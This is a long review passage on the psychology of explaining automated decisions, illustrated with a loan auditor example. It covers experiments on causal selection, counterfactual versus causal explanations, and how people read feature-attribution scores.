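The devices were also hard to work out by observation. Their parts often activated by themselves, links sometimes failed, and a pattern could have more than one starting point, so the devices met neither of Rothe and colleagues' two conditions for learning well by observation. A deterministic credit model with a complete log should be easier to work out.

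In the two-part example, an explanation helps mainly by revealing the causal direction, which the auditor of a credit model already knows. The auditor's difficulty is that income and area vary together. A true and complete explanation would help with this too, but the experiment didn't include that situation. It also had no group that could set the parts and see what happened, so the comparison with observations doesn't show whether an auditor with access to the model should request an explanation or run a test.

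### What the choice of cause implies

Most explanations mention one or two causes and leave out the rest. People draw conclusions from which causes are mentioned, as well as from what is said about them. *Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2022) gives the example of a student who needs to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. If she says, "I got in because I passed anatomy," a listener will probably guess that anatomy was the exam she had been likely to fail.

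The guess works because people follow a pattern when they choose which cause to mention. If an outcome needed two causes together, they usually cite the abnormal one, meaning the one that was unlikely or broke a rule. If either cause would have been enough, they more often cite the normal one. Kirfel and colleagues tested whether listeners can use this pattern to infer, from the cause a speaker mentions, first how normal that cause was and then the causal structure.

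Some participants watched two billiard balls roll towards a third. Each of the first two had to get past a blocker, which let one through 20% of the time and the other 80%. In one version the third ball went through a gate only if both balls hit it, and in the other one hit was enough. Other participants watched two employees set off a motion detector, although their boss had told one of them to stay away. Everyone first chose an explanation for a scene in which both balls got through or both employees came in. They then learned which explanation a fictional participant called Ben had chosen, and judged which scene he had seen.

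In the first experiment, 154 people knew the causal structure and judged whether Ben's cause was normal. On a scale where 100 meant certainly abnormal, they averaged 85 when the outcome needed both causes and 41 when either was enough.

The second experiment is closer to an audit. Its 143 participants knew which cause was normal but not whether the outcome needed both causes. When they chose explanations themselves, 87% cited the abnormal cause if both were needed, compared with 33% if either was enough. On a scale where 100 meant certainty that both were needed, their average rating was 74 when Ben cited the abnormal cause and 27 when he cited the normal one. The type of norm made no difference to these judgments.

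An ideal listener could infer whether both causes were needed from the rates at which people cite each cause. If the two structures are equally likely beforehand, an explanation that cites an abnormal cause gives a probability of 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725 that both were needed, close to the average rating of 74. An explanation that cites a normal cause gives 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or 0.16, so the participants drew a weaker conclusion from a normal cause than they could have. Kirfel and colleagues mistakenly give this second figure as 0.275, which is 1 − 0.725, because they argue that Bayes' rule makes the two inferences symmetrical.

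The same arithmetic error affects the paper's account of individual differences. The 80 people who followed the usual pattern in their own explanations changed their ratings by 59 points depending on which cause Ben cited. The 44 who always cited the abnormal cause changed theirs by only 31. The paper derives this difference from Bayes' rule and some assumed citation rates. When the arithmetic is corrected, those rates predict almost equal changes for the two groups, so the observed difference still needs an explanation.

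Participants had an easy version of the task. They chose between two structures and had practised on similar scenes. The researchers had also excluded about a third of recruits in the second experiment, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks. Still, an auditor may make the same kind of inference without noticing it. Suppose 80% of a lender's applicants have a high income and 20% live in area A. The model approves someone with both, and a loan officer explains that it did so because she lives in area A. A listener will tend to conclude that the model requires both. If a program wrote the explanation by picking the first reason on a list, its choice of reason is not evidence that the model requires both, but a reader may still conclude that it does.

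### Explanations chosen for someone else

The cause a speaker cites also depends on what the listener can do about it. In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues had 590 people play a game in which two switches turned on at random, one 80% of the time and the other 20%. After a round in which both turned on, a teammate who didn't know these chances asked why the team had scored or lost a point. The teammate could then influence one switch in the next round.

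Suppose the team scores only if both switches are on, and the teammate can turn one on by hand. Turning on the unlikely switch gives an 80% chance of another point, because the other switch usually turns on anyway, while turning on the likely switch gives a 20% chance. A helpful speaker should therefore say that the team scored because of the unlikely switch.

The best answer can change while the rule stays the same. Suppose the team loses a point when both switches are on. If the teammate can lower one switch's chance of being on by 20 percentage points, the unlikely switch is better to mention, because its chance falls to zero. If the teammate can set one switch's chance to 10%, the likely switch is better to mention.

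Participants' choices broadly followed this logic, but they often answered that both explanations were equally good, which was the more accurate reply because both switches had contributed. A model that gave usefulness a weight of 0.84 and accuracy a weight of 0.16 had a correlation of 0.81 with their choices, compared with 0.61 for usefulness alone and 0.47 for accuracy alone. In *A communication-first account of explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2026) have since developed a formal theory of causal explanation that also starts from conversation.

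An explanation can be useful to its intended reader and still mislead an auditor. A lender that wants to help a rejected applicant may mention her income but not her postcode, because she might be able to raise her income before she applies again. The auditor shouldn't treat that omission as evidence that the model ignores postcodes.

Usefulness to the listener is also easier to measure than causal understanding. *Effective explanations support planning under uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on finding a route across a map, and scores explanations by how efficient and reliable the resulting paths were. People with explanations navigated better than people without them, and higher-scoring explanations helped more. But a person can follow good directions without learning why the route works.

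### True explanations that make people less accurate

A different research group, Navarre, Konuk and colleagues (2024), tested whether the choice of cause in an explanation matters when people also have observations. For *Functional Rule Inference from Causal Selection Explanations*, they recruited 298 people online for a game with four urns. In each round the player drew one ball from each urn, with a 90% chance of a coloured ball from urn A, 60% from B, 40% from C and 10% from D. The player won with coloured balls from both A and D, or with a coloured ball from C. Participants had to infer this rule.

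Everyone saw the same ten rounds, which contained only four distinct draws. One group saw nothing else. A second group also got an explanation of each result that cited the cause that two existing models of causal judgment predict people would normally pick. A third group got explanations that cited other causes the researchers counted as having played a part. Participants then predicted the result of all 16 possible draws, including the 12 they had not seen.

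The published estimates imply that a typical participant got about 75% of the predictions right with observations alone. Well-chosen explanations raised this to about 81%, while the other explanations lowered it to about 69%. Always predicting a win would have scored 62.5%, because 10 of the 16 draws win.

This experiment avoids some of the problems with *Show and tell*. The two groups given explanations saw the same draws and received explanations in the same format, so neither format nor information about order can account for the 12-point difference between them. But no group received explanations alone, so the experiment can't establish how much people used the observations.

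The fall from 75% to 69% suggests that a true explanation can be worse than none if it draws attention to a minor cause. But part of the harm may have come from the explanation's imprecision, not just its choice of cause. When a draw had coloured balls from A and C but not from D, the third group was apparently told that it had won because of A and C, although A made no difference without D.

Konuk, one of the researchers, describes two possible reasons why well-chosen explanations help. Listeners may infer the rule the speaker had in mind from the cause the speaker chose, as in the billiard experiments. Or the explanation may direct their attention to certain inputs, so that they revise their beliefs about those inputs more than others when they look at the data. He favours the second account, partly because it doesn't require the speaker and listener to share expectations.

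If attention is what matters, auditors who have been taught that a program doesn't choose reasons as a person would may still be misled, because a letter that cites a minor input could direct them to the wrong columns of the log. Auditors could try to prevent this by writing down what they infer from the log before reading any explanation, though neither experiment tested this.

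## Counterfactual explanations of automated decisions

Nam, Navarre and their colleagues tested explanations of imaginary devices and urns. Other psychologists have tested explanations of an app's decisions, mostly by comparing counterfactual explanations with plain causal ones. Computer scientists like counterfactuals because they suggest what a person could change to get a different decision, and Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, says several hundred algorithms generate them. But Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21% of which included any test with users.

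### What one counterfactual establishes

Suppose the lender's model declines an applicant who earns £21,000 and lives in area B. The lender tells her, "We would have approved you with £5,000 more income." If this is true, an auditor knows that the model declines her at £21,000, which the log already shows, and would approve her at £26,000 if nothing else changed. Her income therefore made a difference to the decision.

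The model may still use postcodes. It might approve anyone who earns at least £26,000, or it might require £20,000 in area A and £26,000 in area B. The lender's statement is true either way. Under the second rule, though, the applicant would also have got the loan on her present income if she had lived in area A, and the lender could truthfully have told her that instead.

Income may also matter for only some applicants. Suppose the model requires an income of £26,000 from tenants but approves all homeowners. If the applicant rents her home, the lender's statement about her is true, but income has no effect on decisions about homeowners.

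One counterfactual can rule out two of the four rules that fit the 90 matching rows of the loan log, which were "income only", "area only", "both needed" and "either enough". If an auditor considers the four rules equally likely, there is a 75% chance that the model uses area, since three of them do. Suppose the auditor then learns that the model would have approved a low earner in area B if she had had a high income. This excludes "area only" and "both needed", so the chance that the model uses area falls to 50%.

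How the lender chose its explanation also matters. If either condition is enough, two counterfactuals are true of this applicant, one about income and one about area. A program that picks between them at random will mention income half the time, so a mention of income favors the income-only rule and lowers the chance that the model uses area to 33%. If the lender always mentions income when it truthfully can, the chance stays at 50%. The auditor can settle the question by running the model once more with the same low income in area A.

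Warren and colleagues describe the common view that counterfactual explanations should use features people can change, since telling a loan applicant to be younger doesn't help. Software built on this principle won't mention age or ethnicity, however much the model relies on them, so an auditor looking for those inputs won't find them in its explanations.

### Predicting a drink-driving app

Warren and colleagues recruited 127 adults online to test SafeLimit, a simulated app that classified people as over or under the legal alcohol limit for driving. Its five inputs were weight, units of alcohol, duration of drinking, gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty. The app applied a standard formula for blood alcohol, so the same inputs always gave the same decision.

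To write the counterfactuals, the researchers took a random case and changed one input in steps of one unit of alcohol, 15 minutes or 15 kilograms until the decision flipped. For gender and stomach fullness, they switched to the other value. If the decision never flipped, they tried another case.

Participants first judged 40 cases and saw the app's decision after each one. One group of 41 also saw a counterfactual explanation (e.g. John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4). Another group of 43 saw a causal explanation (e.g. John was over the limit because he drank 4 units). The remaining 43 people saw only the decision. Everyone then predicted the app's decisions on 40 new cases, without feedback or explanations. The accuracy figures below cover both phases, and the ratings are totals from two questionnaires given at the end.

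| Explanation | Accuracy | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| None | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The people without explanations saw the inputs and the decision for each case, much as someone reading a log would. The counterfactual group's accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher, or about four more correct answers out of 80. The difference was statistically significant, but guessing between two answers would have scored 50%, so even the counterfactual group hadn't learned much about the app. The causal group didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

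The counterfactuals also contained more information. Each one gave the app's decision on a second, altered case, while a causal explanation only pointed to an input of the case on the screen. In the first phase, the counterfactual group saw the app's decisions on 80 cases, many of them close to the legal limit, while the causal group saw 40. If people had used the extra cases well, they should have clearly outperformed the causal group. The gap was 2.2 points, which could have been chance.

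Opinions of the explanations differed more between groups than accuracy did. People who got counterfactual explanations trusted the app more and were more satisfied than people who got causal ones. Those who got causal explanations gave lower ratings than those who got none, though this difference wasn't significant. Warren and colleagues compare the mismatch between ratings and accuracy to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work. An auditor's satisfaction with an explanation is weak evidence that they could predict the model's next decision.

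Between the first and second phases, people also got better at cases where the researchers asked them to consider gender or stomach fullness, but not weight, units or duration. One possible reason is that gender and stomach fullness each had only two values in the materials, while weight had 36 and duration had 60. Readers of a loan log may similarly learn the effect of owning a home sooner than the effect of income. But the improvement didn't depend on the type of explanation, so it is better evidence about how people learn from cases than about counterfactuals.

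Warren, Byrne and Keane (2024) later extended this work in *Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems*. In a 2026 review, Byrne still concludes that people predict an AI system's decisions better with counterfactuals than with no explanation, but that causal explanations help just as much.

### Familiar and unfamiliar decisions

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, made counterfactual and causal explanations more alike by leaving out the numbers. For example, Zoe "would have been over the limit, if she had drunk more units of alcohol", or she was under the limit "because she drank few units of alcohol". They ran four experiments with 720 adults, all recruited online.

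About half the participants used SafeLimit. The rest used ChemSafe, an invented app that judged whether a chemical was safe to handle. It had the same cases and logic as SafeLimit, but its inputs had technical labels such as pH and occupational exposure limit. This let the researchers compare a subject people know something about with one they don't.

Participants saw 16 cases with the app's decision and an explanation, and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then judged 16 new cases without explanations. All the cases were hard because they were close to the limit. No group saw the app's decisions without explanations, so these experiments compare counterfactual and causal wording but can't show how much either adds to a log.

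The 177 people in the first experiment predicted an app's decisions. They found counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations, but the groups given each type were equally accurate. Average accuracy was 66% for the drink-driving app and 56% for the chemical app. For the chemical app, that is about nine correct answers out of 16, where guessing would give eight.

Byrne's theory of how people understand counterfactuals could account for the higher ratings. According to the theory, a counterfactual makes people think of two possibilities from the start, what happened and what could have happened, while a causal statement makes them think only of what happened. In one eye-tracking experiment, people heard that if a shop had had roses it would have had lilies. They looked back and forth between a picture of both flowers and the same picture crossed out. When they heard a factual conditional,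 they looked mainly at the picture of both flowers. Thinking of two possibilities may make an explanation feel more informative without making the system's next decision easier to predict.

In the second experiment, 173 people imagined that the new cases described their own situation and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Celar and Byrne counted a decision as accurate if it matched the app's. This time, people who had read counterfactuals were more accurate than those who had read causal explanations. Celar and Byrne conclude that counterfactuals may be useful when people make their own decisions.

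The detailed results suggest another reading, that counterfactuals mostly made people more willing to drive or to handle the chemical. People who had read counterfactuals chose to go ahead more often than people who had read causal explanations, whether the app judged a case safe or unsafe. They therefore agreed with the app more often on safe cases and less often on unsafe ones. Judging by the midpoints of the published confidence intervals, they went ahead about 15 percentage points more often in safe cases and 8 points more often in unsafe ones. Overall accuracy rose by about 3.5 points because the gain on safe cases was larger than the loss on unsafe ones.

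Celar and Byrne suggest instead that explanations help most when they mention a bad outcome, as a counterfactual does when someone is under the limit. But all participants had read explanations of both good and bad outcomes, and the new cases came without explanations. The wording of the earlier explanations seems unlikely to help with only one kind of new case, unless it made people more or less cautious in general.

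### When the app has it backwards

In the last two experiments, Celar and Byrne reversed every decision and every explanation. The drink-driving app now classified people as over the limit because they had drunk few units. The 184 people in one experiment predicted the app's decisions, and the 186 in the other made their own. The table gives the share of answers that matched the app's decisions, with the first two experiments for comparison.

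| App | Task | Correct app | Reversed app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink-driving | Predict the app | 66% | 42% |
| Chemical | Predict the app | 56% | 52% |
| Drink-driving | Decide for oneself | 63% | 43% |
| Chemical | Decide for oneself | 57% | 53% |

People who used the reversed drink-driving app predicted its decisions less accurately than chance. They had seen 16 decisions that contradicted what they knew about alcohol, and they rated the explanations low for helpfulness, so many had probably noticed that something was wrong. Yet they kept predicting sensible decisions, and they were more confident than people who used the chemical app. Counterfactual and causal explanations again led to equal accuracy, and people no longer found the counterfactual ones more helpful.

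A rough calculation can separate what people learned from what they already knew. Since the reversed app gave the opposite answer in every case, the two scores of someone who relied only on common sense would add up to 100%. A higher total suggests that people learned something from the app. For predictions, the total is 108% for both the drink-driving app (66 + 42) and the chemical app (56 + 52). If learning helped equally with both versions, it added about four points to each score. For people's own decisions, the totals are 106% and 110%, which gives three and five points.

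By this estimate, people learned little from either app, and about as much from the unfamiliar one as from the familiar one. They were more accurate with the correct drink-driving app because of what they already knew. The estimate compares different groups of people, whose average age was 25 in the first experiment and 39 in the third, so the exact figures aren't reliable.

Auditors often look for ways a model departs from common sense. Suppose a coding error makes the lender's model count savings against an applicant. An auditor could read a dozen accurate explanations of this and still expect the model to favour savers. Celar and Byrne suggest that people assume an AI system is trying to reach the right decision and can do so. Their participants weren't asked to look for faults, and someone looking for them might have done better. Auditors can guard against this assumption by testing themselves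 on cases where the explanations and common sense predict different decisions.

### From the model to the world

A counterfactual explanation of a model's prediction can also change what people believe about the world. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) tested this in two experiments with 364 adults from the UK and Ireland.

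Participants read about a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary, and considered nine factors. Some could plausibly raise a salary, such as an advanced degree. Others seemed irrelevant, such as owning an office plant, or were more likely to result from a high salary, such as renting a penthouse.

In the first experiment, 30 people heard nothing about AI. Another 31 learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The other 32 also got a counterfactual for each factor, for example, that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then answered two main questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100. For the office plant, the questions were whether they would expect people who have one to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom get one in the hope of raising his salary.

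People who had read the counterfactuals were more willing to recommend the changes than either of the other groups. But they didn't rate the factors as better predictors of salary than people who had seen only the system's prediction did. This suggests that the counterfactuals affected beliefs about causes in particular. Ratings for a degree and for the sector Tom worked in didn't change significantly, perhaps because people already thought these factors raised salaries.

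In the story, changing the office-plant input would have changed the AI system's prediction, so the counterfactuals were true of the system. The mistake was to infer that buying a plant would change Tom's pay. An auditor could make the same mistake about the lender's model. After learning that the model would have approved an applicant had they lived in area A, the auditor may start to believe that living in area B causes people to default, and then see nothing wrong with the postcode rule.

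Tešić and Hahn describe the effect in the first experiment as fairly small and the sample as too small to detect it reliably. They therefore ran a second experiment with 271 people and found the effect again. They also tested a correction by giving half the participants in each group a note warning them not to confuse correlation with causation. For the counterfactual group, the note explained that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations concerned those correlations, not what actually caused higher salaries. These participants saw the note on a separate page and again before they answered the questions.

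Among people who had read counterfactuals, the note reduced willingness to recommend changes to about the level of people who had seen only the system's prediction. But without the note, even people who had seen only the prediction were more willing to recommend changes than people who had heard nothing about AI. The note seems to have removed the extra effect of the counterfactuals, but it may not have removed the effect of hearing that an AI system uses a factor. The experiment can't show whether the correction lasts once the reminders stop.

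The note's wording could also mislead an auditor, who might read that the explanations are "only" about correlations and conclude that changing the postcode wouldn't change the model's decision, when it would. A better warning would state that an input changes the model's output but may not change whether someone repays a loan. Tešić and Hahn didn't ask participants which factors affected the AI system's predictions, so their results can't show whether the note made people worse at identifying those factors.

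The experiments did not test causal explanations. A statement such as "the system predicted a low salary because Tom has no office plant" might mislead people as much as a counterfactual one, so the experiments aren't a reason to prefer causal wording.

### Rival causes and simple stories

Someone who finds the lawn wet in the morning may assume the sprinkler came on. If they then hear that it rained overnight, they will probably become less sure about the sprinkler, even though both could have wet the grass. Psychologists call this causal discounting.

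Some discounting is reasonable. In the four-rule example, a true counterfactual about income should lower the auditor's estimate that the model uses area from 75% to 50%, or to 33% if a program chose the explanation at random. An auditor who assumes the model uses either income or area but not both will lower the estimate to zero. The auditor would then stop investigating postcodes because of the lender's statement about income, although the chance that the model uses area would still be at least one in three.

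A preference for simple explanations could lead to the same mistake. In experiments Tania Lombrozo published in 2007, people explaining a patient's two symptoms preferred a single disease that caused both over two separate diseases, unless the evidence for two diseases was strong. A reader of the lender's explanation may likewise prefer a model that uses income alone over one that uses income and area. But Warren and colleagues cite a study in which people seemed to favour counterfactuals that changed three or four features. Tešić and Hahn suspect that explanations with several features would have less effect on people's beliefs about causes, but they haven't tested this.

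People can also draw too few conclusions from an explanation. Those who hear that lightning leads to a forest fire will usually infer a fire from a lightning storm, but are less likely to do so if reminded that the leaves on the ground must be dry. An applicant who hears that £5,000 more income would have got her the loan may doubt it when she remembers her unpaid credit card bill. If the lender's statement is true, her doubt is mistaken, because the counterfactual changes only her income and leaves her debts as they are.

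Most of the evidence for these tendencies comes from lay people judging everyday events. Professional auditors may be less prone to them, particularly if they write down which inputs they have not yet tested.

### Counterfactuals or plain causes

The experiments give little reason to prefer counterfactuals to causal explanations for predicting an AI system's decisions. An auditor also needs to know which inputs a system ignores, and the experiments didn't test whether participants could work this out. Every input of the drink-driving app affected its decisions, so someone could have done well without being able to tell a model that uses postcodes from one that doesn't.

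The better argument for counterfactual explanations is that an auditor can check them. To test "We would have approved you with £5,000 more income", the auditor can submit the same application with that one change. "We declined you because of your income" doesn't specify what income would have changed the decision.

When an application fails for two reasons, counterfactuals are also harder to use misleadingly. The low earner from area B, for example, might apply to a model that requires both a high income and an address in area A. The lender can say it declined her because of her low income, and most people would accept this as true. But it can't truthfully say that a higher income would have been enough. A correct counterfactual would also have to mention her area. Software that changes one input at a time, however, will find no counterfactual for her. If it skips such cases, as Warren and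 colleagues did when they prepared their materials, the auditor will never see them.

Counterfactuals can persuade people without informing them. Byrne describes unpublished experiments by Dai and colleagues on a well-known problem in which people choose between two programmes to fight a disease. When an AI system recommended the option they had rejected, a fifth to a quarter of people switched, compared with about half when a human expert recommended it. When the system added that the person's own choice would have led to a worse outcome in earlier cases, between a third and nearly half switched. A similar causal explanation had no such effect. The counterfactual didn't explain how the system had reached its recommendation, so it made people more willing to follow the system without teaching them how it worked.

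People may name different causes when they write a counterfactual explanation than when they write a causal one. In an experiment by Deighan and Byrne, described in Byrne's review, participants read about someone who picked one of two envelopes, found a hard multiplication problem inside and couldn't solve it in 30 seconds. When asked to complete "it wouldn't have happened if", participants tended to mention the choice of envelope, which was under the person's control. When asked to complete "it happened because", they mentioned things outside the person's control, such as the time limit, just as often as things within it. A loan officer explaining what would have changed a decision may therefore talk about the applicant's income, and mention the applicant's postcode only when asked why the model declined the loan. An auditor should ask the officer both what would have changed the decision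 and why the model made it.

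## Feature scores and models of how people read them

A counterfactual explanation usually mentions one or two inputs. Many explanation tools instead give every input a score for each decision, either an unsigned importance or a signed attribution. The reader has to combine these scores into a view of how the model works, and researchers have studied how people do this.

### Five scores for one applicant

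Suppose the lender's model adds up points from five inputs. Someone who earns £40,000 gets no points for income, and each £4,000 above or below that adds or subtracts 0.10. Living in area A adds 0.25, having savings adds 0.15, having no card debt adds 0.20 and having a permanent job adds 0.10. Each of these four subtracts the same amount if it is false. The model approves anyone whose total is above zero.

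A new applicant earns £20,000 in a temporary job, lives in area A, and has both savings and card debt. Her total is −0.40, so the model declines her application.

| Input | Attribution | Importance | Support for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of £20,000 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Area A | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Savings | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Card debt | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Temporary job | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

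The attributions here are the points. They are also the interventional Shapley values if the average income is £40,000 and applicants divide evenly on the other four inputs. For a more complicated model, software has to estimate the scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to do this for the words in a text. Some methods delete or replace a word and measure how the output changes. Others use gradients, which measure how steeply the output responds to a small change. A method called LIME fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around a single case.

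The last column shows a version of importance that keeps only the scores supporting the decision and sets the rest to zero. This hides the model's use of area here, because area counted in the applicant's favour. An auditor who looked only at declined applicants from area A would see zero for area every time.

Scores can reveal causes that software misses when it looks for counterfactuals by changing one input at a time. Suppose again that the model requires both a high income and an address in area A, and approves 45 of the 100 applicants in the earlier log. For a low earner in area B, learning either input first lowers the expected approval rate from 45% to 0, and learning the other then changes nothing. Each input therefore gets a Shapley value of −22.5 percentage points. But the auditor can't tell from the two scores that the model would still decline the applicant if only one input changed.

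### How students read the scores

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) built a cognitive model of someone reading such scores, which is a program that imitates the steps of a person's reasoning. They first asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting an AI system's outputs from five inputs. Each student did two sessions of ten trials, and each session used either no scores, importance scores (the kind in the table's last column) or attributions. In every trial, the student predicted the output without scores, predicted it again if the session had scores, and then saw the system's answer.

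Bin Rawshan and colleagues identified four strategies, for which the table gives plainer names alongside the paper's own.

| Strategy | Name in the paper | What the reader does |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed inputs | Sensitive-features categorization | Picks a few inputs that seem to matter in general and recalls cases with similar values |
| Salient inputs | Salient-features categorization | Looks at the inputs with the highest scores in this case and recalls cases with similar values |
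| Adding up | Attribution sum | Works out which way each input pushes and adds up the scores |
| Score matching | Importance categorization | Ignores the input values and recalls cases with similar scores |

Students without scores used fixed inputs. Students given attributions all added them up, often counting only the longest bars unless the case was close. Students given importance scores used a wider variety of strategies, including all of the last three. Some found the scores confusing and went back to fixed inputs.

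### A formula for memory

In the cognitive model, a reader predicts an output by recalling earlier cases. The weight of an earlier case x′ when the reader looks at a new case x is:

S(x, x′) = e^(−αd + A), where A = −λ ln(Δt)

d is the distance between the two cases, and α sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. A is the activation of the memory, Δt is the time since the reader saw the case, and λ is the rate of forgetting. Bin Rawshan and colleagues set λ at 0.5, which makes the memory part of the weight 1/√Δt, so a case from four times as long ago counts half as much. If activation falls below a threshold, the reader has forgotten the case. The probability of predicting "approve" is the total weight of the approved cases divided by the total weight of all the cases the reader recalls.

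The strategies differ in what they compare. To choose fixed inputs, the model takes each input's average among approved cases and its average among declined cases, and divides the difference by its standard error:

t = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √(s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂)

The s terms are standard deviations and the N terms are numbers of cases. The reader keeps the inputs with the highest values of t.

This strategy can't separate causes from correlates. In the earlier 100-row log, 90% of the people approved by the income-only model live in area A, compared with 10% of those it declined. The t value for area is about 13, so a reader who keeps two inputs will keep area, even though the model ignores it.

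Adding up has its own formula:

P(approve) = σ(ζ Σ aᵣyᵣ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For each input r, aᵣ is the size of its score, and yᵣ is +1 if the input pushes towards approval or −1 if it pushes towards a decline. The parameter ζ sets how strongly the total affects the prediction. Attributions show these directions, but importance scores don't, so the reader has to remember them from earlier cases.

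### One applicant, two predictions

Suppose a reader remembers two earlier applicants. One earned £60,000 in a permanent job, lived in area B, and had neither savings nor card debt. His total was +0.40 and the model approved him. The other earned £36,000 in a temporary job, also lived in area B, and also had neither savings nor card debt. Her total was −0.40 and the model declined her. The importance display would show these scores:

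| Applicant | Income | Area | Savings | Card debt | Job | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | to be predicted |
| Earlier, £60,000 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | approved |
| Earlier, £36,000 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.10 | declined |

The new applicant's scores are identical to those of the man who earned £60,000 and was approved, because the same inputs had equally strong effects, though in opposite directions. A reader who matches scores therefore finds a distance of zero between them. The average squared difference from the declined case is 0.057. If α is 30, close to the average that Bin Rawshan and colleagues estimated for this strategy, the declined case gets a weight of 0.18 before any forgetting. Even if the reader saw the approved case four steps ago and the declined case only one step ago, their weights are 0.50 and 0.18. The reader therefore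 wrongly predicts approval with a probability of 73%.

A reader with the signed scores adds them and gets −0.40. With ζ at 2.8, again near the estimated average, the reader has a 75% probability of correctly predicting a decline.

Adding up the scores can also work with the importance display. A reader who remembers that a low income, card debt and a temporary job all count against applicants gets a total of −0.80 and predicts a decline with a probability of 90%. This reader is more confident than the one with signed scores because the display hides the two inputs that counted in the applicant's favour.

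### Testing 335 people

For the main experiment, Bin Rawshan and colleagues recruited 335 people online, with a median age of 29. Each person predicted the outputs of one of three AI models. One classified people's income, one classified forest cover from features such as elevation, and one rated wine from its chemistry. Each model used five inputs and gave one of two answers.

Participants did two sessions. In each, they trained on ten cases with feedback and then, with no feedback, predicted the outputs for 18 cases with scores and 18 without. The group without explanations never saw scores, but in training they still saw each case and then the AI's output. Their results therefore approximate what people learn from a short log, although log readers don't normally guess each output before seeing it.

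| Scores in training | Scores in the test | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Shown | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Attribution | Removed | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Importance | Shown | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Importance | Removed | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| None | None | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

People who could see the attributions predicted best, but this is weak evidence that they understood the models. Someone who sees that the bars pointing to one label outweigh the others can name the output without knowing what any input does. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, warn that people can get a perfect score on such a test if the explanation reveals the prediction. In the forest task, accuracy fell from 95% to 57% when the attributions were removed, and 57% was about as accurate as people who had never seen any.

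The tests without scores are a better measure of what people had learned about the system. Bin Rawshan and colleagues describe a general trend of lasting gains from training with scores. Averages for the income and wine tasks fit this trend, but only one of the six comparisons with the group that had no scores was statistically significant, the one for people trained with importance scores on the wine task.

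A larger study might find more, because the researchers gave the no-explanation condition only one seventh of the random assignments, which implies about 16 people for each task. The results may also be biased in favour of the scores. A comprehension check excluded another 165 recruits, and people who were to see scores had to answer questions about how to read them, so the groups with scores may have contained more careful readers.

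### Which strategies people used

Bin Rawshan and colleagues inferred each person's strategy by finding which version of the cognitive model best fitted their answers. Among people who saw attributions, the adding-up version fitted best for everyone except those whose answers were best explained by guessing. The fixed-inputs version fitted best for people who saw no explanations.

When importance scores were on the screen, the share of sessions that fitted each strategy varied by task: 37–39% for adding up, 22–35% for fixed inputs, 18–37% for salient inputs and 3–7% for score matching. People in the fixed-input sessions seem to have ignored the scores.

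Adding up was the most accurate strategy with importance scores, and it beat fixed inputs by a statistically significant margin in all three tasks. Salient inputs generally came second, followed by score matching and then fixed inputs, though salient inputs and score matching did badly on the wine task. Among people trained with importance scores, only 32–65% still behaved consistently with adding up after the scores were removed, and the rest went back to fixed inputs. Those who kept adding up were more accurate on average, but the difference was not statistically significant for income or forest cover.

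Random responding best fitted the answers of 14.2% of participants, and the researchers excluded these participants when comparing strategies. The share was almost the same in both sessions, so growing boredom doesn't seem to be the cause.

These figures don't show that teaching people to add up the feature scores would make them more accurate. More able or attentive people may be more likely to choose that strategy. The comparison is also partly circular, because adding up the scores usually gives the AI's own answer. People who predict accurately for any reason will therefore tend to look as if they added up the scores, while people who add carelessly may look as if they used another strategy.

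The evidence for the cognitive model is also weaker than the paper suggests. The model assigned higher probabilities to people's actual answers than three standard machine-learning models did, but it has more adjustable parameters. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, it scored 25.7 for people with attributions, while a small neural network scored 21.3 (lower is better). A model that gave every answer a 50% chance would score 25.0. Each fit used only 18 answers, so many of the individual labels are probably unreliable.

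Bin Rawshan and colleagues also used the cognitive model to run virtual experiments, each with 100 simulated people per condition. The results suggest that without scores, more training cases help up to a point and more inputs make prediction harder. They also suggest that with attributions on the screen, people are accurate after very few training cases. The researchers present these results as hypotheses to test on real people. The result for attributions follows almost directly from the design, since a simulated reader who adds up the bars on the screen hardly needs earlier cases.

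### Heatmaps and image classifiers

Software usually displays feature scores for an image as a heatmap over the picture. Colin and colleagues tested whether people trained with heatmaps could predict an image classifier's outputs after the heatmaps were removed. They ran their experiments online with 1,150 people and used 30 per group after filtering out uncooperative participants.

In training, participants saw images with the classifier's outputs. One group had no explanation, six groups had heatmaps from different methods, and a control group had maps that carried no information about the classifier. Everyone then predicted the outputs for new images, without maps. This design avoids the leak in the *CoAX* test because nobody could get the answer from the explanation.

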